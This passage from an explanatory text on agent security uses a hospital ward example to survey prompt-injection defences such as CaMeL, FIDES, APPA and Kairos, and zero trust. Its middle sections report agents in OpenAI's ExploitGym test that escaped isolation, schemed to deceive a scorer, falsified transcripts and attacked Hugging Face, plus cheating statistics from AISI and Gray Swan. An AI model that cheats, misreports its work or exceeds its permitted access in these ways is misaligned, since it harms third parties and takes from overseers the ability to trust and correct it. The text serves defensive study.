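for every possible output y of the model, gate(y) complies with the policy,

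where gate(y) is whatever the surrounding code does in response to y. The dose checker already meets this condition for the ward's dose limit. David C recommends concentrating on safeguards of this kind, which contain no language model and limit what the system can do, instead of just trying to keep malicious text away from the model.

### How reading lowers a model's privileges

David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model that reads emails from strangers should have no tools that its owner wouldn't let a stranger use.

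The rule follows from Biba's low-water mark, under which a program's integrity level drops to that of the least reliable data it has read. Let the model start at level i₀, and give each text the level of the party who could have written it. After the model has read texts from parties p₁ to pₙ, its level is

i(model) = min(i₀, i(p₁), …, i(pₙ)).

If every tool requires a minimum level, the model can now use only the tools the least privileged of these parties could use. Reading something from a more privileged party never raises the level again. *ClawMMU* (2026) applies the same rule to an agent's stored memory, so a summary of an untrusted document remains untrusted in later sessions.

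A single scale doesn't suit a hospital, where a clinic and a laboratory may each do things that the other may not. It is more accurate to use the set A of permitted actions:

new A(model) = A(model) ∩ A(party).

Suppose the ward's model can at first fetch any patient's record and submit a draft for any patient, and that the hospital lets a clinic propose treatment only for the patient it refers. Once the model has read the clinic's letter, it is allowed only to submit drafts for that patient. The intruder can no longer use the letter to obtain other patients' records, but can still propose 10 milligrams of apixaban for this patient. If the hospital didn't allow a letter to lead to any draft, the assistant couldn't do its job.

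Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a similar principle, that untrusted input an agent has taken in must not be able to trigger any action that could do harm. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six ways to restrict an agent to a narrower job.

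| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get the model to pick a different action from the list, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what those calls contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, and the agent then combines the answers | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
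| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Falsify the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The agent program deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence whatever the model extracted from the request |

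All six patterns make it harder for an attacker to choose the agent's actions, but none ensures that the agent works with correct data.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual-model pattern with labels on data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. On the ward, it would go through these steps:

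1. A planning model reads the hospital's request but no letters. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from a letter, the interpreter gives the letter to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a number.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
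5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

The program might look like this:

```
letter = fetch_letter(patient)
dose = ask_quarantined_model("Which dose of apixaban?", letter)
submit_draft(patient, "apixaban", dose)
```

The intruder's command reaches only the quarantined model, so it can't add a line to the program or call a tool. It can still make the quarantined model return 10, so CaMeL needs labels as well as two models. The hospital could write a policy that refuses any dose labeled as coming from the clinic until someone has confirmed it.

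Unlike an ordinary agent program, CaMeL's interpreter can limit this policy to doses from letters, because it gave the quarantined model only the letter. Doses from the record need no phone call.

The drawback is that the planning model has to write its program before it sees any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that developers first have to describe the exact format of every tool's results, though only once per tool. Referral letters are harder to plan for because a sensible next step may depend on what the letter contains. For example, if it mentions kidney disease, the assistant should look up the latest blood test.

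Labels are also easy to get wrong. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's labels can miss a leak when a program leaves a variable unchanged. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" if the patient does not have HIV. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program changes it. For a patient with HIV, the variable stays "yes" and still counts as public, so the program may email its value to anyone. The leak is in the difference between the two runs, as with the clinic's late appointment reminders.

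Garby and colleagues built an agent on a small programming language and used a proof checker to prove that its labels are sound. In 1,296 test runs with attacks on banking tasks, all but two attacks failed.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system designed to let an agent still adapt to what it reads. FIDES keeps the usual loop in which a model chooses one tool call at a time. If a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents.

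The planning model can also limit the form of the answer, for instance to yes or no, and FIDES records this limit in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, far too little to contain a command, so designers can let the planning model see it and choose its next step based on it. The assistant could then ask whether a letter mentions kidney disease and look up the blood test if it does.

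A one-bit answer can still do a lot of harm on the ward. If the question is whether the patient has recently had a blood clot, a false "yes" makes the higher dose of apixaban look justified. Limiting an answer's size limits the commands an attacker can put in it, but does little to make a wrong answer less dangerous.

FIDES has two basic policies. An action with consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted text influenced it, and information may go only to people who are allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues prove that the labels prevent an agent from copying secrets directly to an outsider. An outsider who can see the order of the tool calls may still infer something about the secrets. The researchers accept this because a stricter rule would block too much ordinary work.

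In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent writes programs, and a type checker rejects unsafe ones before they run. The paper's example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may use only entries from a certain database. Only the function that queries this database can create a value of the type "trusted entry", and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts only values of that type. A hospital could define a "confirmed dose" type in the same way. Programs can call further agents, which must follow the same rules or stricter ones.

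### Adding up the labels of a record and a letter

APPA, a system by Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, shows most clearly how labels combine. Each label is a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the information and t is its level of trust. When an agent's conversation takes in new information, the labels combine as

(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

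When two pieces of information are combined, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result is only as trusted as the less trusted piece. Suppose there are two trust levels, "trusted" and "suspicious", and the possible readers are the nurse, the doctor, the pharmacist and the clinic. The clinic has addressed its letter to the ward's doctor and nurse.

| Step | Label of the new information | Label of the conversation afterwards |
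|---|---|---|
| Start | – | {nurse, doctor, pharmacist, clinic}, trusted |
| Read the patient record | {nurse, doctor, pharmacist}, trusted | {nurse, doctor, pharmacist}, trusted |
| Read the referral letter | {nurse, doctor, clinic}, suspicious | {nurse, doctor}, suspicious |

Suppose a draft order requires a trusted conversation and has to reach both the nurse and the pharmacist. The assistant could submit one after reading the record, but not after reading the letter, because the conversation is no longer trusted and the pharmacist is no longer a permitted reader. It also can't reply to the clinic, because its answer might reveal something from the record.

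Reading more data can't loosen the label, because an intersection never gains members and a minimum never rises. A trusted laboratory result that everyone may see leaves the label at {nurse, doctor}, suspicious. Each change removes at least one reader or one level of trust, so this label can change at most five times, and after the fifth change nobody may receive anything. An agent that handles many documents will soon be unable to do much, even if nobody attacks it.

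Most systems simply refuse a call at this point. APPA also tells the agent what would make the call acceptable. There are four routes:

- **A missing step.** If the policy requires an identity check before any order, the agent can have someone do the check and then try again.
- **A ruling on one call.** A pharmacist could approve this exact draft. The approval doesn't change the label, and the agent can't reuse it for another draft.
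- **A trusted transformation.** Ordinary code could remove the details that the pharmacist may not see and give the result a new label.
- **A temporary branch.** A copy of the conversation reads the letter and returns only a drug from a list, a dose and a number of times per day. APPA then discards the copy.

With a branch, the intruder's sentence never enters the main conversation, but the hospital still has to decide in advance whether to trust the dose the branch returns. Kravchenko and colleagues stress that a fixed format restricts the form of an answer but doesn't ensure that it is true, so a dose of 10 fits the format whether or not it is correct.

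The APPA evaluation used three models on 24 tasks from an existing benchmark and 20 office tasks written for the study. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, and the agents completed between 64% and 91% of the tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. On the office tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% with all four routes available, 56.5% without branches, and 35% when APPA didn't suggest routes. Most of the usefulness therefore came from recovery. The 1,320 runs repeat the same 44 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be.

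### Kairos

A monitor that checks tool calls can miss a script that the agent writes and runs itself. Kairos, by Hempel and colleagues, avoids this by monitoring the edge of the agent's virtual machine, where tool calls and scripts all appear as file operations or network requests. The whole agent stays outside the trusted computing base and nobody has to modify it, so Kairos also works with closed commercial products. It offers three guarantees:

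1. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

These guarantees hold even if the agent is completely hostile, provided that the virtual machine has no other way out and the monitor works. They don't ensure that the monitor releases the right effects.

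For each effect, the monitor first checks whether a rule forbids it. If not, it checks whether the values that determine the effect, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source, and whether the data may go to its destination. If both checks pass, it releases the effect. Otherwise it defers the decision and lets the agent continue with a copy of the files or a stand-in reply until a person or a second language model decides.

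Deferral helps because an attack's first step often looks harmless. In one of Hempel and colleagues' examples, an online guide tells a programming agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Many legitimate guides give similar advice, so the monitor holds the script back instead of refusing it. When the script later runs inside the virtual machine, it tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The monitor blocks the attempt, and the second model now has good reason to discard the script.

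A monitor outside the agent can't follow a value through the model, so Kairos treats a value as trusted if it matches one from a trusted source. On the ward, this could fail by coincidence. If the patient record is a trusted source and lists 10 milligrams of some other drug, the intruder's 10 milligrams of apixaban would match it.

### How much work the agents still get done

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat applications. Costa and colleagues used it to test FIDES, and Hempel and colleagues used it to test both Kairos and CaMeL. The table compares each system with an unprotected agent. The figures for completed tasks come from runs without attacks, and those for FIDES are averages over the four applications.

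| System | Model | Successful attacks, before and after | Completed tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 0.2% | 82.7% → 38.0% |
| Kairos, refusing every unclear case | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → about 3% | 82.7% → 42.7% |
| Kairos, with a language model deciding unclear cases | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |

Fixed rules stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agents then completed only half of the tasks or fewer. Kairos regained the rest by letting a language model make the decisions that the rules left open. In runs without attacks, the rules alone released 83% of effects. The most useful system here therefore depends on a model's judgement, but only within limits that ordinary code sets.

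Better models lose less of their ability to complete tasks. FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, and 8 points more with GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues also report completing more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL.

AgentDojo's attacks are becoming outdated. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that none of a selection of them worked on a recent model, even without protection. Of the paper's own new attacks, 17.5% succeeded against the unprotected agent and 2.5% against CaMeL. CaMeL completed 27.5% of the tasks, while another defence completed 90% but let 7.5% of the attacks succeed. A hospital might reasonably prefer either defence, depending on what harm a successful attack could do.

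Against an attacker who rewrote each injection over six rounds, Kairos reduced the success rate from 52.4% to 8.8%. The simulated tools in these benchmarks run without a virtual machine, so the results measure how well Kairos makes decisions, not whether anything could escape one. In separate measurements, the monitor added about 2 milliseconds to each file operation and 1 millisecond to each request, far less time than a model takes to answer.

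### Harm that these checks don't prevent

Hempel and colleagues exclude harm that an agent causes only through the text of its reply, and Costa and colleagues' policies normally treat replies to the user as harmless. On the ward, however, a nurse acts on the reply, so it can be as dangerous as a tool call. The intruder could get the model to add to the draft a note claiming that the clinic had confirmed a recent clot by phone.

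Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a similar risk in a chatbot that answers questions about medication leaflets. They suggest using the model only to find the relevant passages, which the chatbot then displays instead of the model's own words. Everything on the screen then comes from the leaflet, although a manipulated model might leave out a warning. The hospital could use ordinary code to show every line about apixaban from the record and the letter next to the draft, so the nurse would see 5 milligrams and 10 milligrams side by side.

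An action can also be wrong even when the policy permits it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, checks the authority behind each part of a tool call separately. For example, an error log may supply the name of the file to repair, but may not determine which tool is used or whether the repair counts as approved. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the repair can still be wrong when every part of the call has proper authority. Likewise, a dose can be wrong even when the hospital allows a clinic to supply it.

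*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes another problem, in which untrusted text distorts an agent's decision without giving it any instruction. The paper proposes that a decision should depend only on the parts of the text relevant to the task. An agent that met this standard would still copy the wrong apixaban dose, because the dose is the part of the letter it is supposed to use.

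Policies are hard to write in advance when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES blocks most of these by design. The attacks that got past Kairos exploited such tasks, because the second model treated the document's instructions as the user's. The ward assistant's task is similar, since it has to let letters influence treatment and nobody can list in advance every case in which a letter should override the record.

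Finally, checking the actions a system takes doesn't ensure that it takes the ones it should. Nikolaou and colleagues partly address this by examining CaMeL's program before it runs. They can require, for instance, that whenever the program opens a ticket for a security incident, it later closes the ticket. If the program violates such a rule, the planning model gets an explanation and can correct the program.

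This would catch a program that submits a draft without asking anyone to confirm the dose. It wouldn't help the patient whose kidneys fail three days after admission, because the program has finished by then and no new one has started. Blocking a draft can also endanger a patient who needs apixaban if nobody writes the order by hand. Engineers need a hazard analysis to find such cases.

### What the hospital still trusts

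Taking the model out of the trusted computing base still leaves a lot in it. *Agent libOS* gives an unusually frank list of what remains: the code that manages the agent, the Python interpreter, the storage system, the operating system, outside services as far as each one's role requires, and any administrator who can edit the database. If someone uses the graphical interface, the list also includes that interface and all the software it is built from.

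Someone must also assign the labels correctly. APPA's guarantees assume that every tool's description is accurate, and CaMeL treats the user's request and some tools' output as trusted. If a ward secretary pastes a paragraph from a referral letter into the patient record, and the hospital labels the whole record as trusted, the intruder's dose is labeled as trusted too.

With a design like CaMeL's, the hospital would rely on at least the following:

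| Who or what | Trusted to |
|---|---|
| Whoever assigns the labels | Mark text from outside as untrusted, even after someone has copied it |
| The interpreter and its policies | Check every tool call |
| Whoever confirms a dose | Ask the patient or the clinic, and not just reread the letter |
| The model provider | Keep patient data secret |

The hospital doesn't have to trust the planning model or the quarantined model to enforce the rule that no unconfirmed dose from a letter reaches the nurse. But it also wants each patient to get every drug they need. If the quarantined model overlooks a drug in a letter, there is no draft to check, so the hospital has to trust that model to find every drug.

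## Treating the model as an actor with authority of its own

Designs such as CaMeL and Kairos protect against a model that an attacker has taken over. But even without an attacker, an agent can do something its owners never planned.

*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes a harmless case at Anthropic, where Clinton is deputy head of security. An agent that helps engineers deal with technical faults could read logs, post in the company's chat system and draft documents, but it couldn't change code. In November 2025 Anthropic gave it a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and changed nothing else. During a fault, the agent found the cause before any engineer arrived, then asked another agent, which was allowed to write code, to fix the problem. A person reviewed the fix before it took effect.

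The agent had permission to post messages, and used it in a way that nobody had expected. If A₁ is the set of actions open to the first agent and A₂ the set open to the second, and the second does whatever the first asks, then the first can in effect bring about anything in

A₁ ∪ A₂.

Reading a letter from a clinic should shrink the set of actions a model may take, but access to a helpful colleague enlarges it.

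Clinton concludes that companies should govern such agents the way they govern people. On this view, an agent is more like an employee than a program. It has delegated authority, decides how to do its work, and may act against the people it works for without an outsider's help.

### Three sources of bad action

A language model can do harm because someone has steered it, because it has made a mistake, or because it pursues a goal that its owners don't want. A goal here means a result that the model's actions keep tending towards even when obstacles change, and it doesn't imply feelings or awareness.

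Training could give the model on the ward an unwanted goal. Suppose the provider trained it to produce drafts that people approve, and nurses more often reject drafts that mention a conflict between documents. The model may have learned to leave such conflicts out.

| Source of the bad action | Example on the ward | Boundary that helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steers the model | The intruder's sentence makes the model prefer the letter | The trust boundary between the clinic and the hospital, because designers can restrict what the model may do after reading outside text |
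| The model makes a mistake | The model overlooks that 10 milligrams was only for the first week | The safety boundary, with the model inside it, because the analyst asks what could give the model a false picture of the patient |
| The model pursues an unwanted goal | The model hides the conflict between the letter and the record | A trust boundary around the model itself, inside the safety boundary |

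Labels that track where data came from don't help when the model itself has an unwanted goal. The letter and the record may both be trustworthy, and the model may have read them correctly. The hospital therefore needs checks between the model and everything it can affect, whatever the model has read. These checks also stop some of the actions the model takes because someone steered it or because it made a mistake.

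### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a target program and retrieve secret text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

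The best account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it could remove confidential details from the report.

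The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. Most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had received such tasks. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages and began leaving messages there. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them worked together on ways to deceive it.

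They were wrong about this. OpenAI had not set up that check, and they could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. METR had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scoring program and 21 as wanting to help other agents, but METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

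Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, explaining, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that refused to join because the activity was malicious. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR left much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose errors the researchers sometimes noticed only later. About 5% of the attacking agents were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest were copies of an internal research model. The scale of the messaging is therefore better established than the motives behind it.

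Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports similar conduct on a much smaller scale at the security firm Xbow, which once forgot to switch on its safeguards during a lab test. Its agent broke into a system and stole credentials.

### What the incident did to the two boundaries

OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another, but they all fetched software from the same store. An agent's requests left traces there that other agents could see, so information flowed in both directions. By Kim and colleagues' definition, there was a trust boundary between every pair of agents, and nothing checked what crossed it.

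Agents were already leaving messages in the store in late June, when one of them gained administrator access to it. OpenAI told METR that it dealt with the weakness behind that access, and on 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the store, which wiped the old messages. But by 8 July agents were communicating through the new copy.

The connection also created new controllers. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 agents in a random sample of 30 had received work that originated with it. A control structure drawn for isolated agents would have no arrows between them, so an analyst would not have asked whether a command from one agent to another could be unsafe.

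The agents also had a trust problem among themselves, because any of them could post under any name. After an accidental impersonation, some of them started signing their messages cryptographically, and they had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. A valid signature could show which agent had given an order, but not whether anyone at OpenAI had authorised it.

Hugging Face had no part in the test, so an analyst who considered only the test's intended operation would have had little reason to list the company among those the test could harm. But the agents' environment depended on what they could reach, whatever the test was for. Once they could reach the internet, that environment included Hugging Face and a customer of the cloud company Modal whose rented computing space the agents took over.

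The hospital has to ask the same question about its agent program. The program's three tools reach only the record, the letters and the order system. But if assistants on several wards share a software store or a message queue, each may be able to affect the others' patients.

### Insider or fallible controller?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that agents inside an organisation can pose insider threats. It defines an insider threat as the potential for someone who has authorised access to an organisation, or an understanding of it, to harm its data or systems, intentionally or not. Clinton goes further and calls an agent that drifts from its owner's intent "indistinguishable from an insider attack".

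A company that treats an agent as a possible insider limits its access, has someone else approve important actions, and keeps records where the agent can't alter them. An STPA analyst treats the agent as a fallible controller and tries to remove the reasons it would issue a harmful command.

For the July incident, the STPA approach suggests remedies that a search for disloyal insiders could miss. The agents had a false process model of the scoring. If OpenAI had told them that nothing would read their transcripts, they would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face. But they would probably have handed in the flags they had calculated, and OpenAI would have recorded false results. A better remedy would be to let agents report that a task is impossible and give them credit when they are right, which removes a reason to cheat.

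STPA is less helpful when a controller falsifies the information its supervisors receive. OpenAI gets feedback about its agents from their transcripts. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% falsified some entries, in what appeared to be small tests. The agents' written reasoning was almost always about deceiving the scoring program and very rarely about deceiving people, but a false entry misleads whoever reads it. An analyst who thinks of the agent as a fallible controller will readily consider a broken sensor but may not consider a controller that tampers with the sensor, which an analyst who plans for insiders would consider from the start.

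The ward could use STPA to identify which drafts the language model must not write and what feedback it lacks. It could also use the insider model, which gives the hospital a reason not to rely on the language model's own summary when investigating a bad draft.

### Where the employee analogy fails

An employee who breaks into another company may lose their job or go to prison. A model has no legal liability, and the prospect of failure may not deter it much either. In the July incident, agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, so other agents could learn from the results.

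Some person or organisation therefore has to answer for what the agent does. Clinton finds this straightforward when an employee at the keyboard uses an agent as a tool. Accountability becomes ambiguous when an agent acts with someone's authority in systems that person isn't watching. On the ward, the nurse approves each draft but doesn't see how the model chose between documents, so the hospital should decide in advance who answers for that choice.

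Agents also act much faster than employees. Clinton cites a survey in which organisations took 67 days on average to contain an insider incident. In July, the agents went from their first method of extracting Hugging Face's internal data to running their own programs on its servers in about eleven hours. An insider-risk programme that relies on interviews and periodic reviews would respond far too late.

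Motives are hard to verify in people, and in some ways harder in models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, defining cheating as leaving the permitted scope or taking an action that the rules prohibit. All five models tried to cheat without being prompted to, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 67 of 475 runs. AISI calls these figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

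Axios reports that the models often failed to admit what they had done when AISI questioned them afterwards. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. AISI cautions that cheating does not imply a humanlike intent to deceive. The July agents were also inconsistent. One asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and another said no because that would be social engineering, even though the agents were using a hacked computer at the time.

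In other ways a model is easier to investigate than a person. No employer can read an employee's thoughts, whereas METR could read written reasoning that the agents had done little to disguise. But AISI found that reading a model's reasoning does not reveal every case of cheating.

An employer can also test a model far more often than it can test a job applicant. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often agents cheat. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of every variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another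 team was still using. The table combines figures from Faisal and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough to matter when a hospital chooses a model. But a low rate in a test doesn't show what many copies would do if they could communicate. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs, while over 90% of the established users of the July message board joined the attack. The figures aren't directly comparable, because most of the July agents ran on a different model and many were already looking for ways to cheat. Still, a thousand human employees would differ in character more than a thousand copies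 of a model, and some of them would probably have reported the attack to the police.

### Do goals matter if the model is already untrusted?

A designer who already treats the model as an untrusted program may consider its goals irrelevant. If the surrounding code enforces a policy for every possible output, it doesn't matter whether a bad output comes from an injection, an error or a goal. Talk of goals also encourages people to read human motives into a program's behaviour.

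This is right for any rule that ordinary code can enforce alone, such as the dose limit. But the ward also depends on judgement, and there the hospital has to know how often its safeguards fail together. Suppose one copy of the model writes the drafts and a second copy reviews them, and each lets a misleading draft through once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, both fail on about one draft in 10,000. If half of the writer's failures come from a tendency the reviewer shares, both fail on about one draft in 200, fifty times as often.

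The source of the bad action determines when copies fail together. If an attacker steers the copies, they fail together when they read the same malicious text, so it helps to keep the letter away from the reviewer. If the copies make mistakes, they fail together on the same difficult cases, where a reviewer with better information may do well. But copies with the same unwanted goal can fail together even if they read different documents, because the goal comes from their training. The July agents had many different tasks and still joined the same attack.

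In METR's own investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the copy of GPT-5.6 Sol reviewing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy suggested that the first might even have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. METR found no evidence that either copy was lying, and poor judgement could explain both reviews, but the safeguard was weaker either way.

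Thinking about a model's goals helps to predict where correlated failures will occur, even though engineers can describe failures as correlated without using the word "goal". In July, the cheating arose mostly where agents could not succeed honestly. The closest equivalent on the ward is a case where the model can't reconcile the letter with the record but still has to produce a draft that a nurse will approve. The hospital should test the model on such cases, and it shouldn't count a second copy of the model as an independent safeguard for them. Ordinary code that shows the nurse both doses would be a better safeguard, because it doesn't share the model's training.

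## Zero trust and the end of the network perimeter as a ground for trust

The agent program has to send what the ward's language model writes to the hospital's other systems as a request over a network. Many organisations used to accept such requests mainly because they came from inside the network. In this approach, called perimeter security, a firewall filters traffic at the edge of the network, and the systems behind it largely trust one another. In effect, the organisation draws one trust boundary around everything it owns.

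Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, compare perimeter security to a medieval castle with thick walls, a moat and one guarded gate, where anyone who gets inside can reach everything. An intruder who steals a receptionist's password can move on to the payroll computer and then to the patient records. Security engineers call this lateral movement. A dishonest employee is already inside the network. The perimeter also no longer encloses everything it should protect once staff work from home and applications run on a cloud company's machines.

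The firewall has a further weakness for the ward assistant, because a referral letter brings an outsider's words into the hospital without any break-in, and the agent program that acts on them is on the trusted side of the firewall.

### BeyondCorp

Google's answer was to stop treating its internal network as safer than the public internet. Its BeyondCorp project put the company's internal applications on the internet, behind an access proxy, a program that checks each request before passing it on. Ward and Beyer describe what happens when an engineer opens the tool for reviewing code:

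1. The laptop presents a certificate, a digital proof of identity that Google gives only to devices it manages and lists in its inventory.
2. The access proxy sends the engineer to a login page, which asks for two proofs of identity and issues a short-lived pass.
3. The proxy checks that the engineer belongs to the engineering group, that the device is in good standing, and that Google currently trusts both enough for this application.
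4. If every check succeeds, the proxy forwards the request. It repeats step 3 for every later request.

The procedure is the same in a coffee shop and in a Google office. A laptop without recent security updates may lose access even at headquarters.

Google moved its staff to the new network gradually. Software on each device first recorded which traffic the new network would have blocked. If the new network would have allowed more than 99.99% of the device's traffic over 30 days, the software began blocking the rest, and after another 30 successful days the device was ready to move. Ward and Beyer, who worked at Google, report that large groups switched with no effect on their productivity, but they give no figures on whether attacks became rarer.

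### NIST's version

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's general guidance on this approach, published as Special Publication 800-207, advises organisations to assume that an attacker is already on the network. A request from inside the network therefore gets no extra trust, and the organisation has to decide explicitly who may use each resource. In 2004 the Jericho Forum publicised the weaknesses of relying on network location, and John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester.

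A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point in front of the resource carries out the decision. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which applies the rules, and a policy administrator, which signals the enforcement point to open or close the connection. Together, the decision and enforcement points do much the same job as Anderson's reference monitor, but for a whole organisation instead of one computer.

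Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets, which they describe as ideals that an organisation may not fully achieve.

| Tenet | Example on the ward |
|---|---|
| Treat every data source and computing service as a resource | The patient record, the letters and the order system each need protection |
| Secure all communication, wherever it takes place | The agent program encrypts its requests even inside the hospital |
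| Grant access to one resource for one session | Permission to read letters doesn't include permission to submit drafts |
| Let the policy depend on current conditions | An agent program on an outdated server may read records but not submit drafts |
| Monitor the security of every device | The hospital checks that server for missing updates |
| Verify identity and permission before access, and keep re-evaluating them | A nurse dismissed at noon loses access in the middle of a session |
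| Collect information and use it to improve security | Staff study refused requests and correct the rules |

Some trust remains behind every enforcement point. Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport, where security staff check passengers once and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. They call the area past the checkpoint an implicit trust zone and recommend making it as small as possible, because the checkpoint can't control what happens there.

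Suppose the hospital puts one enforcement point in front of a data centre that contains both the patient record and the order system. An agent program that gets in to read a record may also be able to reach the order system. A separate enforcement point in front of each would prevent this. But the order system would still contain a small implicit trust zone, where the code that sends orders to the pharmacy relies on the code that records the nurse's approval.

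### Smaller trust boundaries, the same safety boundary

Zero trust keeps trust boundaries but moves them closer to the applications they protect. Under Google's BeyondCorp, bringing a laptop into the office no longer gives it access to internal applications, so the boundary around the office network matters much less. Google has replaced it with a boundary in front of each application. A threat modeler must therefore draw more boundaries than before, each around a smaller area.

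Zero trust also creates new trusted components. Google depends on its device inventory, personnel records, login system and access proxy. If nobody records that an engineer has left the company, the proxy may keep letting that engineer in. Rose and colleagues warn that a compromised policy administrator could allow access to resources that should be off limits, and they want organisations to log and audit every change to its configuration.

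The safety boundary stays where it was because it depends on what the designers can change. Verifying the sender of every letter gives the hospital no more control over how clinics write letters, how the national body sets dose limits or how the model provider trains its model. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation can't impose its internal policies on outsiders.

The control structure inside the safety boundary does change, because the policy engine becomes another controller. A hazard analyst has to ask what happens if the engine refuses a draft that a patient urgently needs. Losing contact with the engine could affect every patient at once, since according to Rose and colleagues it could stop an entire organisation from functioning.

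### One tool call under zero trust

Suppose the hospital applies zero trust to the ward assistant. A nurse logs in and asks for draft orders for a new patient. The model reads the patient record and the intruder's letter, then writes a tool call that submits 10 milligrams of apixaban twice a day. The agent program sends the call to an enforcement point in front of the dose checker. The enforcement point queries the policy engine, which decides whether to let the call through.

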